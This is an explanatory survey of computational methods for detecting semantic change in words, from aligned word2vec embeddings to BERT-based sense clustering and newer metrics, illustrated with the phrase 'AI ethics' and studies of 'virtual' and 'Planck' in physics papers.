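Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, even if they never occur in the same sentence. "Car" and "motorcycle", for example, both occur near "highway" and "gasoline". Nobody chooses what each number in a vector represents, and it is usually hard to tell.

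To compare two vectors, researchers measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the lengths of the vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity. A word's "nearest neighbours" are the words whose vectors are most similar to its own, which means they are used in similar contexts. They need not appear next to it in a text.

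### Lining up two periods

Researchers comparing periods usually train a separate set of vectors on each time slice, but the coordinates of different sets are not directly comparable. The models' predictions depend only on dot products, which stay the same when all the vectors are rotated together, so each set's orientation depends on its random starting point. According to *Statistically Significant Detection of Linguistic Change* (2014), even two models trained on exactly the same text can give words the same nearest neighbours but different coordinates. Wevers and Koolen compare aligning the sets to making sure that north is at the top when looking at maps from different periods.

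The standard remedy, orthogonal Procrustes alignment, became popular through Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*. Let W₁ and W₂ be tables that hold the vectors of the same words in the earlier and later period, one word per column. The method looks for the matrix R that brings the first table as close as possible to the second:

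R = argmin ‖QW₁ − W₂‖, over all Q with QᵀQ = I

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences between matching entries, which measures the total mismatch. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the angles between word vectors within a period unchanged. An exact solution is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the SVD of W₂W₁ᵀ.

An invented two-dimensional example shows what alignment does. Each word is an arrow of length one on a sheet of paper, and an angle gives its direction.

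| Word | Early direction | Later direction | Later direction, turned back by 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| "robot" | 10° | 100° | 10° |
| "agent" | 30° | 120° | 30° |
| "privacy" | 70° | 160° | 70° |
| "fairness" | 90° | 180° | 90° |
| "AI ethics" | 20° | 170° | 80° |

Without alignment, every word seems to have changed a lot. Four words have turned by 90°, which gives a cosine distance of 1, and "AI ethics" has turned by 150°. Rotating the later set back by 90° returns the four words to their original positions and leaves "AI ethics" 60° from where it started. This is its real change, a cosine distance of 0.5, as it moved from between "robot" and "agent" to between "privacy" and "fairness".

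That correction relied on knowing which words had not changed, but a Procrustes fit is computed without that information. The fit brings all the words as close as possible to their own earlier vectors, including the words that changed. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021) criticizes this objective as self-contradicting. In the example, the best overall fit is a turn of about 101°. The four stable words then seem to have moved by 11°, and the distance for "AI ethics" shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.35.

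With 99 stable words instead of four, the error would be half a degree. Alignment therefore works well if most words keep their meanings, which is a fair assumption for a large collection of general books. The assumption is riskier for a corpus of AI papers, because much of the field's technical vocabulary changed at the same time.

Some researchers avoid alignment. In *Time-Out*, Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019) used "temporal referencing", which gives the word under study a different label in each period and trains a single set of vectors on the whole corpus. They found that this produced less noise than alignment and did better on both artificial changes and a hand-made test set. The method is attractive for studying one phrase, but it treats the meaning of every unlabelled word as fixed. For "AI ethics", that would include "AI" unless the researcher labels it too.

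### Measuring the movement

The simplest measure is displacement, the cosine distance between a word's old and new vectors after alignment. The main alternative measures turnover among the word's nearest neighbours. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Cultural Shift or Linguistic Drift?*, take every word among the target word's 25 nearest neighbours in either period. They list the target word's similarity to each of these words, making one list for each period, and calculate the cosine distance between the two lists.

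In the two-dimensional example, the similarities of "AI ethics" to "robot", "agent", "privacy" and "fairness" are 0.98, 0.98, 0.64 and 0.34 in the early period and 0.34, 0.64, 0.98 and 0.98 in the later one. The distance between these lists is 0.21, which cannot be compared directly with the displacement of 0.5 because the two are on different scales. A rotation would not change the distance between the lists, because each list uses only angles within one period.

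Gonen and colleagues use an even simpler version, counting how many of a word's 1,000 nearest neighbours are the same in both corpora. A small overlap indicates a large change. They found that ranking words by this overlap gave more consistent results than the alignment method when they retrained the vectors from a different random start. The neighbours also show how a word's use changed, which a score such as 0.21 does not. In the example, the two nearest neighbours of "AI ethics" change from "robot" and "agent" to "privacy" and "fairness".

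The choice of measure affects which changes a researcher finds. Across several historical corpora, Hamilton and colleagues found that displacement gave higher rates of change for verbs and neighbour turnover gave higher rates for nouns. "Actually", "must" and "promise", whose meanings shifted in ways linguists consider regular, showed more change when measured by displacement. "Gay", "virus" and "cell", which gained senses through social or technological change, showed more by neighbour turnover. Six words are a small sample, and the larger comparison uses nouns as a stand-in for cultural change. Still, "AI ethics" is a noun phrase whose use depends heavily on technology and politics, so neighbour turnover is probably the better measure for it.

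Neither measure shows whether the change went in an expected direction. Agrawal (2026), in *A Computational Approach to Measuring Semantic Change in Sanskrit Literature*, tests this with "anchor" words for an old and a new sense. The Sanskrit word *asura* went from meaning "lord" to "demon", so its old anchors relate to gods and its new ones to demons. A shift passes if the word's similarity to the new anchors, minus its similarity to the old ones, rises between the periods. Of 21 shifts that Sanskrit scholars had already documented, 19 passed. One could test "AI ethics" this way, with "robot" and "agent" as old anchors and "privacy" and "fairness" as new ones, but the researcher would have to decide what the two senses were before choosing the anchors.

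Gonen and colleagues prefer the term "usage change" to the usual "meaning change", which they think is misleading. In one test, they compared tweets by younger and older celebrities. The neighbours of "assist" include "points" and "scored" in the younger group's tweets, and "coordinate" and "deploy" in the older group's. Vectors can differ in this way without any time passing, because athletes and officials use "assist" for different things.

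### Known shifts and proposed laws

Hamilton and colleagues tested the method on six datasets in English, French, German and Chinese, dividing them into decades. The largest contains about 850 billion words from English books digitized by Google and spans 1800 to 1999. The Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) has only about 410 million words but is balanced by genre. The Chinese data covers only 1950 to 1999.

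They first checked whether the vectors reproduced 28 shifts that earlier scholars had documented. "Broadcast", for example, should have moved towards "radio" and away from "seed". In their corrected results, word2vec vectors from Google Books showed every shift in the right direction, and 88.9 percent of the shifts were statistically significant. On COHA, a smaller corpus, word2vec showed 87.5 percent in the right direction and 50 percent significant, compared with 95.8 and 62.5 percent for SVD.

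This is good evidence that vectors carry information about historical meaning, but not that alignment works. The test only measures the similarity between two words within each decade, and rotating a decade's vectors to align them with another's does not change that similarity.

A second test did depend on alignment. For each method, the researchers listed the ten words in English fiction whose vectors moved the most between the 1900s and the 1990s, then checked them against dictionaries and other sources. Seven of the ten words had changed meaning for word2vec, compared with four for SVD and one for uncompressed PMI vectors. "Wanting", for instance, had gone from meaning "lacking" to meaning "desiring".

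"Romance", "special" and "cover" wrongly appeared on the lists because some of the scanned novels included advertisements on their covers. Hamilton and colleagues classed "male" as borderline because its meaning had not changed but it had become common in discussions of gender equality. They used fiction for this test because scientific terms dominated the list for all English books, which reflected a change in the kinds of books in the sample. Even with billions of words of text, a large displacement does not establish that a word's meaning changed, though it is a reason to investigate the word.

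Hamilton and colleagues then proposed two laws. According to the "law of conformity", frequent words change more slowly. According to the "law of innovation", words with more senses change faster than equally frequent words with fewer. In symbols, a word's rate of change Δ depends on its frequency f and its number of senses d as

Δ ∝ f^a × d^b

where a is negative and b is positive. Across the datasets, a ranged from −1.24 to −0.30 and b from 0.08 to 0.53. The team rescaled the rates before fitting the model, so these exponents do not translate directly into statements such as "a word twice as common changes half as fast".

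Hamilton and colleagues also measured a word's number of senses indirectly, by checking whether the words that occur near it tend to occur near each other. If they do not, the word appears in unrelated contexts and counts as having many senses. By this measure, "yet", "always" and "even" are among the words with the most senses, and "photocopying" is among those with the fewest.

The laws remain in dispute, partly because a later team found the same patterns in control data, according to *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018). Whatever causes these patterns, they matter to anyone studying a phrase that has gone from rare to common. If "AI ethics" seems to change quickly at first and slowly later, the method may produce the same result for any phrase with the same rise in frequency. Researchers can check this by comparing it with other phrases that became common at the same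 rate.

### Dutch newspapers and the history of concepts

Wevers and Koolen adapted these methods for historians. They link regions of vector space to Koselleck's semantic fields because both are sets of related words. Researchers can narrow a region by adding word vectors together. For example, adding "pilot" and "landing" to "plane" gives a vector that points towards aircraft, while adding "line" and "angle" gives one that points towards geometry.

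Wevers and Koolen compared *abortus* (abortion) with *democratie* (democracy), using word vectors from Dutch newspapers in five-year periods. Both words became more frequent, but the vector for "abortion" moved considerably while the one for "democracy" stayed fairly stable. The neighbours of "abortion" help to explain the difference. They included "tuberculosis" and "pregnancy" in the early 1950s, and later "contraception", "sterilization" and "legalization".

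The sense of the word probably changed little, since a reader in 1950 would have recognized the procedure that newspapers were discussing in 1975. But the questions it raised had shifted from medical to legal and political ones. A conceptual historian might well count that as a change in the concept, though a lexicographer might not.

Word vectors can also help trace a concept back to before its current name was in use. Wevers and Koolen describe a tool called ShiCo, which follows a network of related words from period to period. Researchers can use it to trace "efficiency" back to before the word entered Dutch public debate, through terms such as "rationalization" and "market forces". They could similarly trace "AI ethics" back through "machine ethics" or "computer ethics". This would reduce the dependence on a hand-picked search string, but as with dynamic topic models, a person would still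 have to judge when the earlier terms referred to a different concept.

Wevers and Koolen also describe the method's limits. They cite a recommendation of at least 100 million words per time slice, which few historians have. The usual form of alignment requires the same vocabulary in every period, so researchers must drop words missing from any period, which are often the new words a historian most wants to study. Scanning errors add to the problem by splitting a word's occurrences among several false spellings. Wevers and Koolen recommend starting with a clear hypothesis and checking the results against control words, which makes it harder to pick out only the neighbours that fit a story.

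### Ten years of AI papers

Most of these studies cover a century or more, but AI research changes over much shorter periods. *Semantic coordinates analysis reveals language changes in the AI field* (Zhu, Xu and Rudzicz, 2020) uses a separate set of word vectors for each year to look for shifts in meaning in 37,464 AI papers from 2007 to 2016. The corpus has about 434 million words, slightly more than COHA, which covers two centuries.

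Zhu and colleagues placed each word under study on a scale between two other words. The position of "deep" on the scale from "rigorous" to "neural" in a given year is

log [ cos(deep, rigorous) / cos(deep, neural) ]

A positive value means that "deep" is closer to "rigorous". They fitted a straight line through the ten yearly values and used its slope as the speed of the shift. To reduce random variation, they trained the vectors four times and averaged the slopes.

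"Deep" moved towards "neural" with a slope of 0.23, the steepest of the 40 shifts examined. "Neural" was its nearest neighbour every year from 2012, the year of AlexNet, an image-recognition system whose success drew many researchers to neural networks. In this case there is a good argument that the dominant meaning changed, since "deep" had become a technical term for networks with many layers.

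The "rigorous" end of the scale is less convincing. "Rigorous" was among the nearest neighbours of "deep" only in 2007, along with "nonetheless" and "certainly", and these words look like noise from a year with few papers. The shift also does not mean that deep learning research lacked rigour, because Zhu and colleagues chose the scale, and another pair of words would have described the same movement differently.

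"Collaboration" moved from "competition" towards "communication", but with a slope of only 0.016, about a fifteenth of that for "deep". Zhu and colleagues connect this with a rise in the number of authors per paper and suggest that the two together might indicate a more benign environment for collaboration. But in several years the neighbours of "collaboration" include "facebook", "transportation" and "trade", which suggests that many of the papers were analysing networks of collaborators as data, alongside social, transport and trade networks. The shift may therefore reflect a change in what AI researchers studied rather than in how they treated each other.

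The directions of the shifts were fairly robust. When Zhu and colleagues replaced one-year slices with longer ones, 90 percent of the directions stayed the same with two-year slices and 87.5 percent with three-year slices. Four of the 40 were too unstable to count as shifts, including one for "proposal" that changed direction in one of the training runs.

They also dropped the requirement that alignment be a pure rotation, which changed only two of the trends. A pure rotation would not have affected their scale, which uses only angles within a single year. The looser alignment can stretch the space and change those angles, so it could have introduced avoidable error.

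Fedorova and colleagues applied the method to "AI", using a million English web pages from each of three periods. In 2011–2015 the nearest neighbours of "AI" included "multiplayer", "NPCs" (game-controlled characters) and "RPG" (role-playing game). In 2020–2021 they included "chatbots" and "robotics", and from 2024 "generative", "ChatGPT" and "LLMs" (large language models). The dates are when a program copied each page, so the later samples also contain older texts, which would tend to understate the change.

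This is a striking shift in what people on the web meant by "AI". But a philosopher writing about "AI ethics" in 2012 was presumably not thinking of video games, so vectors from general web text would be a poor guide to a phrase that mainly specialists used.

### Limits for a phrase like "AI ethics"

Word2vec normally gives a vector to each string of letters between two spaces, so "AI ethics" has no vector of its own unless someone joins the two words into one unit, or token, such as "AI_ethics". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) describes an automatic way to do this, which joins two words if they occur together often relative to how often each occurs:

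score = (count of "AI ethics" − δ) / (count of "AI" × count of "ethics")

The discount δ prevents the program from creating too many phrases out of very rare words, but it can also make an existing phrase look new. If δ is 20 and "AI ethics" occurs 20 times in an earlier time slice, the phrase scores zero there and remains two words. In a later slice with 2,000 occurrences, it may easily pass the threshold and would then seem to appear for the first time. It is safer to join the phrase by hand in every slice, after deciding whether "ethics of AI" and "artificial intelligence ethics" count as the same phrase.

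Leaving phrases unjoined can also make an ordinary word appear to change its meaning. Dukić, Barić and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings*, trained vectors on 9.5 million news articles from 2000 to 2024. Until 2014 the nearest neighbour of *inteligencija* (intelligence) was "quotient", as in IQ, and from 2015 "algorithm" and "technology" were at or near the top. Dukić and colleagues attribute the change to the rise of AI, and they are surely right. But "artificial intelligence" is two words in Croatian as well, so the vector for "intelligence" was also trained on uses of the longer phrase, and it may have shifted even if Croatian speakers used "intelligence" for people exactly as before.

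"AI ethics" was also rare until recently. When building their vectors, Hamilton and colleagues discarded any word with fewer than 500 occurrences in a period for the Google data, or 100 for COHA. Their list of the most changed words included only words with a frequency above one in 100,000, or about 4,100 occurrences in a corpus the size of COHA. Gao and colleagues found "AI ethics" as a keyword only once in 2014. The phrase occurs more often in full texts than in keyword lists, but a reliable vector for the years before about 2015 would be hard to obtain. In Fedorova and colleagues' data, even the Russian abbreviation for AI was too rare in 2011–2015 to have a vector.

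A vector based on too few examples is worse than no vector, because it can be mistaken for evidence of semantic change. Its position depends partly on chance, and the random error usually increases its distance from the later vector. A similar problem arises when the whole corpus is small in its early periods. Dukić and colleagues had 53 million words for 2000–2004 and 1.75 billion for 2020–2024, and their earliest vectors were much worse at distinguishing synonyms from unrelated words.

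Even with plenty of text, a static vector combines all the senses of a phrase. Agrawal found that the single vector for the Sanskrit word *go* (cow) did not consistently show its metaphorical senses of "earth", "rays" and "speech". Hamilton and colleagues' example of the German word *Widerstand* (resistance) shows the same blending. Its neighbours in the 1900s include "volt", from the electrical sense, and *leisten*, the verb used for putting up resistance to someone. By the 1990s, its neighbours were mostly words connected with opposition to the Nazis. The political sense became dominant, but the vectors alone do not show how common each sense had been before.

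Suppose "AI ethics" has three senses, covering machine conduct, professional conduct and harm from deployed systems. Suppose also that each sense has a vector at right angles to the other two, and that the phrase's vector is their average, weighted by how often people use each sense. Real training only approximates this average. If the shares change from 70, 20 and 10 percent to 20, 20 and 60 percent, the cosine distance between the old and new vectors is 0.51. The same distance could result if everyone replaced all three senses with a new one that partly resembled them. If two rival camps used the phrase equally often in different senses, its vector would fall between those senses and match neither. Distinguishing these cases requires a contextual vector for each occurrence of the phrase.

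## Evidence from single uses grouped into senses

A contextual vector represents one occurrence of a word together with the passage around it. If "AI ethics" occurs 2,000 times in a time slice, a researcher gets 2,000 vectors instead of one and can check whether they form one group or several. Most researchers who trace scientific concepts this way compute the vectors with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a similar model.

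### From a passage to a vector

BERT learned language by predicting hidden words in a passage from the words on both sides. The model starts with a general vector for each word and revises it in a series of layers, 12 in the basic version. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the other words in the passage. The final vector for "ethics" therefore differs between "the AI ethics of care robots" and "the company's AI ethics board". Researchers usually add or average the vectors from the last four layers.

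Generative models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learned to predict the next word, so each word's vector depends only on the text up to that point. In "AI ethics requires that a robot never deceive its owner", all the clues to the sense come after the phrase. Zichert and Simons explain that models like BERT are well suited to detecting semantic change because they use the context on both sides of a word.

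Contextual vectors avoid several problems with static ones. The researcher applies the same model to every period, so the vectors share one set of coordinates and need no alignment. "AI" and "ethics" don't have to be joined into a single token, because their vectors can be averaged. The model is also already trained on the language, so even 20 occurrences from 2012 give 20 usable vectors, whereas word2vec would have to learn the phrase from those 20 examples alone. However, the results depend on the model's training texts, and a model trained mostly on recent writing may assign present-day meanings to words in old passages.

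General-purpose models also handle specialist language less well, so researchers often continue the fill-in-the-blank training on texts from the field they are studying, a step called domain adaptation.

### Averages, pairs and clusters

Once every occurrence has a vector, the quickest way to compare two periods is to average the vectors in each and measure the distance between the averages. Let A be the set of vectors from the earlier period, B the set from the later one, μ the average of a set, and δ the cosine distance. Then

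PRT(A, B) = δ(μ(A), μ(B))

PRT stands for "prototype", the usual name for such an average. Averaging blends the senses again, much as a static vector does.

Average pairwise distance (APD) keeps the uses separate. A computer measures the distance from every early use to every later use and averages the results:

APD(A, B) = (1 / (|A| × |B|)) × Σ δ(a, b), over all a in A and all b in B

Here |A| and |B| are the numbers of uses in the two periods. APD often does well in tests, but it is high for any word with several senses, even if its meaning has not changed, because many pairs combine uses with different senses.

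Clustering is the only one of these approaches that produces senses a person can inspect. In k-means, a common algorithm, the researcher first chooses the number of clusters. The algorithm places that many centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The researcher then reads examples from each cluster, decides what sense it represents, and calculates its share of the uses in each period.

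The silhouette score, a popular automatic way to choose the number of clusters, compares how close each vector is to its own cluster and to the nearest other cluster. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so *In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) searches from 2 to 15 clusters. A researcher who relies on this score cannot discover that a phrase has only one sense.

To compare the shares, researchers use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). If pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of sense i in the two periods and mᵢ is their average, then

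JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The result, in bits, is 0 if the shares are the same in both periods and 1 if the periods have no sense in common.

Suppose the shares of machine conduct, professional conduct and harm are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in an early period and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in a later one. The averages are 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35. For the early period, the sum is

0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.3) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.35) = 0.467 + 0 − 0.181 = 0.286

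The later period gives the same figure, so the divergence is about 0.286 bits. Machine conduct and harm each contribute half of it, and professional conduct contributes nothing. With only 20 uses in each period, chance would produce a divergence of about 0.04 bits on average, so 0.286 would be hard to dismiss as noise.

The divergence depends on the list of senses, though. Merging machine conduct and harm into one sense, "the ethics of what AI systems do", would give shares of 0.7 and 0.3 in both periods and a divergence of 0.

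A different question is how evenly a word's uses are spread over its senses. Shannon entropy measures this:

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Dividing by the logarithm of the number of senses puts the result on a scale from 0, where all uses have the same sense, to 1, where all senses are equally common. In the example, the value is 0.82 in both periods, so "AI ethics" is no more ambiguous than before, although its dominant sense has changed.

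### "Virtual" in a century of physics

In *Expanding conceptual histories*, Zichert, Simons and Wüthrich (2025) used these measures to study the concept of the virtual particle. A virtual particle occurs only in an intermediate stage of a physical process, where nobody can observe it. For example, physicists describe two electrons repelling each other as exchanging a virtual photon.

The corpus contains 692,212 articles from eight journals of the *Physical Review* family, published from 1924 to 2022. The researchers searched for "virtual" instead of "virtual particle" because physicists had written about virtual oscillators and virtual states before they had the full term. They found 126,540 occurrences in 41,786 articles. They adapted BERT to these articles, computed a vector for each occurrence, and compared each year with the one before. They clustered the vectors with k-means, using ten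 clusters, and separately with affinity propagation, which determines the number of clusters from the data.

They found that the dominant meaning fluctuated until about 1950 and then became steadily more stable. This fits the history, since in 1949 Richard Feynman published the diagrams that made virtual particles a standard tool. Over the same period, the word's uses became more varied. Both entropy and the average distance between uses within a year rose for most of the century and levelled off only recently.

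A core use of the word had become established while other uses multiplied. One averaged vector per year could not have shown this combination. The average would have barely moved after 1950, so a historian could have concluded that the word's meaning had settled.

As a cross-check, the researchers used a grammar-analysis program to find which noun "virtual" modifies in each sentence. An earlier version of the study, *Tracing the Development of the Virtual Particle Concept Using Semantic Change Detection* (Zichert and Wüthrich, 2024), lists the most frequent nouns for each decade. The last column below gives their combined share.

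| Decade | Four most frequent nouns after "virtual" | Combined share |
|---|---|---|
| 1920s | cathode, orbit, oscillator, radiation | 56% |
| 1930s | height, level, state, oscillator | 54% |
| 1940s | height, quanta, level, state | 40% |
| 1950s | photon, state, meson, process | 36% |
| 1970s | photon, state, excitation, transition | 40% |
| 1990s | photon, state, transition, correction | 28% |
| 2010s | photon, state, correction, process | 26% |

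The list supports both findings. The most common noun was "cathode" in the 1920s and "height" in the 1930s and 1940s, but "photon" and "state" have been the top two in every decade since. The combined share of the top four nouns fell from 40 percent in the 1970s to 26 percent in the 2010s, so the word now modifies a wider range of nouns.

The nouns are arguably better evidence for the claim about stability than the vectors. Only 384 of the articles containing "virtual" date from before 1950, and an average of a few vectors moves more from year to year by chance than an average of thousands, so some of the stability after 1950 may reflect larger samples. Zichert and colleagues ran permutation tests, which shuffle the vectors of two adjacent years many times to see how large a difference chance would produce. Nearly all the yearly shifts were significant, so they were probably not pure noise,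 but the tests do not show how much of the decline in the shifts came from growing samples.

The pre-1950 articles also make up less than 1 percent of the total, so later usage largely determined the ten clusters. An early use such as "virtual cathode" may have ended up in a cluster that mainly reflects the physics of the 1990s.

Zichert and colleagues also found an unexpected shift in the early 1980s. They suggest that the W boson became less "virtual", in the sense of unobserved, when it was detected in 1983, and they report that the similarity between "virtual" and "boson" dropped at about that time. However, the shift came mainly from the nuclear physics journal, and one would expect the W boson to matter most in the particle physics journal. Zichert and colleagues describe the result as preliminary.

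Two of the printed formulas contain errors that would affect anyone repeating the study. The JSD formula subtracts one period's entropy from the other's instead of adding them, which would give an impossible 1.58 bits in the "AI ethics" example. The formula for the average distance within a year divides by the number of uses instead of the number of pairs, so its result would grow with the corpus even if usage stayed the same. Both errors are probably misprints, since the accompanying text describes the measures correctly. The entropy results do not depend on either formula.

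### "Planck" and the arrival of a new sense

The correct senses of "virtual" are debated, so it is hard to tell whether the clusters are right. *Meaning at the Planck scale?* (Simons 2024, published as a book chapter in 2026) uses "Planck", a word whose senses physicists agree on. It can refer to the physicist Max Planck, a constant, a law of radiation, a system of units, an equation, a German research society or a European space telescope.

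Simons hand-labelled the senses of 2,900 occurrences in papers on astrophysics and high-energy physics, then tested five BERT-type models. For each sense, he averaged the vectors of its labelled uses and checked whether each occurrence was closest to the average for its own sense. He scored the results with F1, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of uses assigned to a sense that truly have it with the share of its true uses that the method found. The three models trained on physics or astrophysics scored above 0.98, while the general-purpose BERT scored between 0.92 and 0.96.

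These scores are probably somewhat too high, because each sense's average included the uses that Simons then classified. Clustering without labels was harder. With five or six clusters, even the specialist models tended to split uses meaning the telescope or the units across several clusters and lose a rarer sense. Simons suspects that k-means itself favours common senses, so it could miss a new one.

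He then clustered more than 300,000 unlabelled occurrences of "Planck" from 1990 to 2022. With PhysBERT, a model trained on physics papers, the five clusters matched recognizable senses, although Planck's law and Planck's constant shared one. References to the telescope overtook references to the units between 2012 and 2013 and were about twice as common from 2014. With general-purpose BERT, one cluster mixed the telescope with the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes particles under random forces.

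In 1996 the European Space Agency approved a space telescope mission and renamed it after Planck. In 1997 the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the distributions of senses of "Planck" in consecutive years rose sharply. The distance between averaged vectors rose only a little, because most physicists using the word still meant the units. Both measures jumped in 2013, when the agency released the telescope's first map of the whole sky. An analyst using only the averaged vectors could easily have dated the change about 16 years too late.

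A similar lag could occur with "AI ethics" if uses about harm grew for several years before they became dominant. But "Planck" is a much easier case, because a telescope and a system of units are plainly different things. A paper on care robots may discuss machine conduct and harm in the same sentence. Zichert and Simons describe a study by E. S. Ahmadi that found researchers use terms more consistently in astrophysics than in sociology. Writing on AI ethics is probably closer to sociology in this respect.

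### Newer measures of change

Researchers usually compare methods on the SemEval-2020 Task 1 benchmark, for which human annotators judged pairs of uses. The English part has 37 words and compares texts from 1810–1860 with texts from 1960–2010. Each method ranks the words from least to most changed, and its score is the rank correlation with the annotators' ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are uncorrelated.

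Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, argue that both PRT and APD can hide a change that affects only a few uses. Their alternative, average minimum distance (AMD), measures the average distance between each use and its closest match in the other period. The averages for early and later uses can be read separately. A new sense of "AI ethics" may have appeared if many later uses have no close early match, and an old sense may have vanished if many early uses have no close later match.

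With AMD, many later uses can have the same early use as their closest match. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore also propose a symmetric version, SAMD, which takes the same number of uses from each period and pairs them one to one, starting with the closest pair.

The difference matters for "AI ethics". The table below applies each measure to the invented shares, assuming that all uses of one sense have the same vector and that the vectors for the three senses are at right angles to each other.

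| Measure | Shares stay at 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Shares become 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| JSD | 0 | 0.29 |
| PRT | 0 | 0.54 |
| APD | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| AMD | 0 | 0 |
| SAMD | 0 | 0.50 |

AMD stays at zero because all three senses occur in both periods, so every use has a perfect match. Real vectors never match this exactly, but AMD is still a poor choice for detecting a change in which sense dominates. SAMD detects this change because half the uses have to be paired with uses of a different sense. APD is already 0.54 without any change, so a single APD score is hard to interpret.

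Goworek and Dubossarsky tested the measures on benchmarks in seven languages. They got their best average score, 0.694, by compressing vectors from XL-LEXEME to a few dimensions and applying SAMD. XL-LEXEME is a model trained to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. On the full vectors, PRT scored 0.643 and APD 0.635. The gain is worthwhile, but the choice of model mattered more. With general-purpose multilingual models, SAMD reached 0.526 and the older measures about 0.35.

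All these methods require researchers to decide whether to treat senses as fixed over time. *Coupled Usage-Sense Processes* (2026) describes a model in which each period has its own senses, and uses in one sense have some probability of passing into each sense of the next period. This would suit a phrase whose senses split or merge, but it requires estimating more quantities from the same texts.

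### Readable alternatives

A linguist can't tell what changed by reading a vector of 768 numbers. Several teams have tried to replace the vector with something readable, and two of the methods use no vectors at all.

*Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) counts the words that stand in each grammatical relation to the target word. In the earlier English texts, the adjectives modifying "plane" include "horizontal" and "vertical". In the later ones, "American" and "military" become more common as the aircraft sense takes over from the geometric one. The paper calculates a JSD for each relation and averages those above 0.5. Applied to "AI ethics", the method might show that the phrase used to precede "theory" and now precedes "board" or "guidelines".

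The same team's second method, presented in *ReFRAME or Remain* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026), uses frame semantics, a theory in which words evoke structured situations called frames. "Buy" and "sell", for instance, evoke the same commercial scene with a buyer, a seller, goods and money. A program labels the frames in each sentence, and the researchers compare each frame's share between periods. For "plane", frames for selling, departing and moving became more frequent, while those for identity and for parts of a whole became less frequent.

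Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, convert BERT's vectors into scores for 65 features, such as "Motion", "Happy" and "Harm". They learned the conversion from 535 English words that people had already rated on these features. For "terrific", which once meant frightening, the scores for "Pleasant" and "Happy" rose between the 1910s and the 2000s, while those for "Harm" and "Fearful" fell.

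The scores below all come from the 37 English words of the SemEval benchmark.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| XL-LEXEME vectors | 0.757 |
| Oda and colleagues, 65 features | 0.667 |
| Plain BERT vectors with APD | 0.645 |
| Phan-Tat and colleagues, frames | 0.306 |
| Phan-Tat and colleagues, grammatical relations | 0.277 |
| Simple word counts | 0.022 |

With so few words, a correlation has to exceed about 0.33 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The scores for frames and grammatical relations are below that, and the gap between 0.667 and 0.645 is too small to mean much. The result for grammatical relations was also fragile, since the English score fell to −0.008 when the researchers kept their software's own word classes and dictionary forms instead of matching the benchmark's.

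XL-LEXEME, the leading model, averaged 0.583 across English, German, Latin and Swedish, compared with 0.239 for grammatical relations. On Latin alone, it scored −0.056 and grammatical relations scored 0.258. A model that scores well on general English may therefore do poorly on an unfamiliar kind of text. *HALTT* (2026), a study of hate vocabulary, adds that researchers rarely test such systems on words that gain or lose a hostile meaning. This gap is relevant to "AI ethics" because some writers use the phrase dismissively.

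Frames are also hard to use in practice because the method needs a reliable program to label them, and the team found none for German, Latin or Swedish. In a check of 30 simple Swedish sentences, one program made 13 questionable choices, including the frame "Cutting" for a sentence that means "I saw a film yesterday".

Given these scores, I would expect the readable methods to be more useful for explaining a change than for detecting one.

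 A researcher could use XL-LEXEME to find out whether "AI ethics" has shifted, then look at its grammatical relations to see how.

### Generative models as measuring tools

Generative models can do parts of this work that used to need a human reader. The most direct use is to show a model two sentences containing "AI ethics" and ask whether the phrase means the same in both. With enough pairs from different periods, the share judged different is a measure of how much the meaning has changed.

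Early results with GPT models were modest and are now mainly of historical interest. Zichert and Simons report that Francesco Periti and colleagues tried a range of prompts with ChatGPT and found the approach promising, but BERT-type models did better, especially on changes over short periods. Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026) report in *The BD-LSC Dataset* that GPT-3.5 struggled even with optimized prompts, while GPT-4 improved when the prompt included well-chosen examples.

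Aloraini and Batista-Navarro tested newer systems on words with both slang and standard senses. GPT-4o, given a few examples, assigned senses best overall. But every system scored only about 0.5 on Macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. Rare slang senses caused most of the difficulty. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what models released in 2026 can do. The choice of measure matters with any model, because a system can label most uses of "AI ethics" correctly and still miss a sense that is just emerging.

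Zichert and Simons describe work by Pierluigi Cassotti and Nina Tahmasebi in which a generative model defines each cluster of uses for a particular period. These definitions then serve as reference points for the rest of the analysis. A definition is easier to check than a list of frequent neighbouring words, because a historian can compare it with the passages it is supposed to cover. *SemBench* (2026) uses the quality of such definitions to test how well a model handles meaning.

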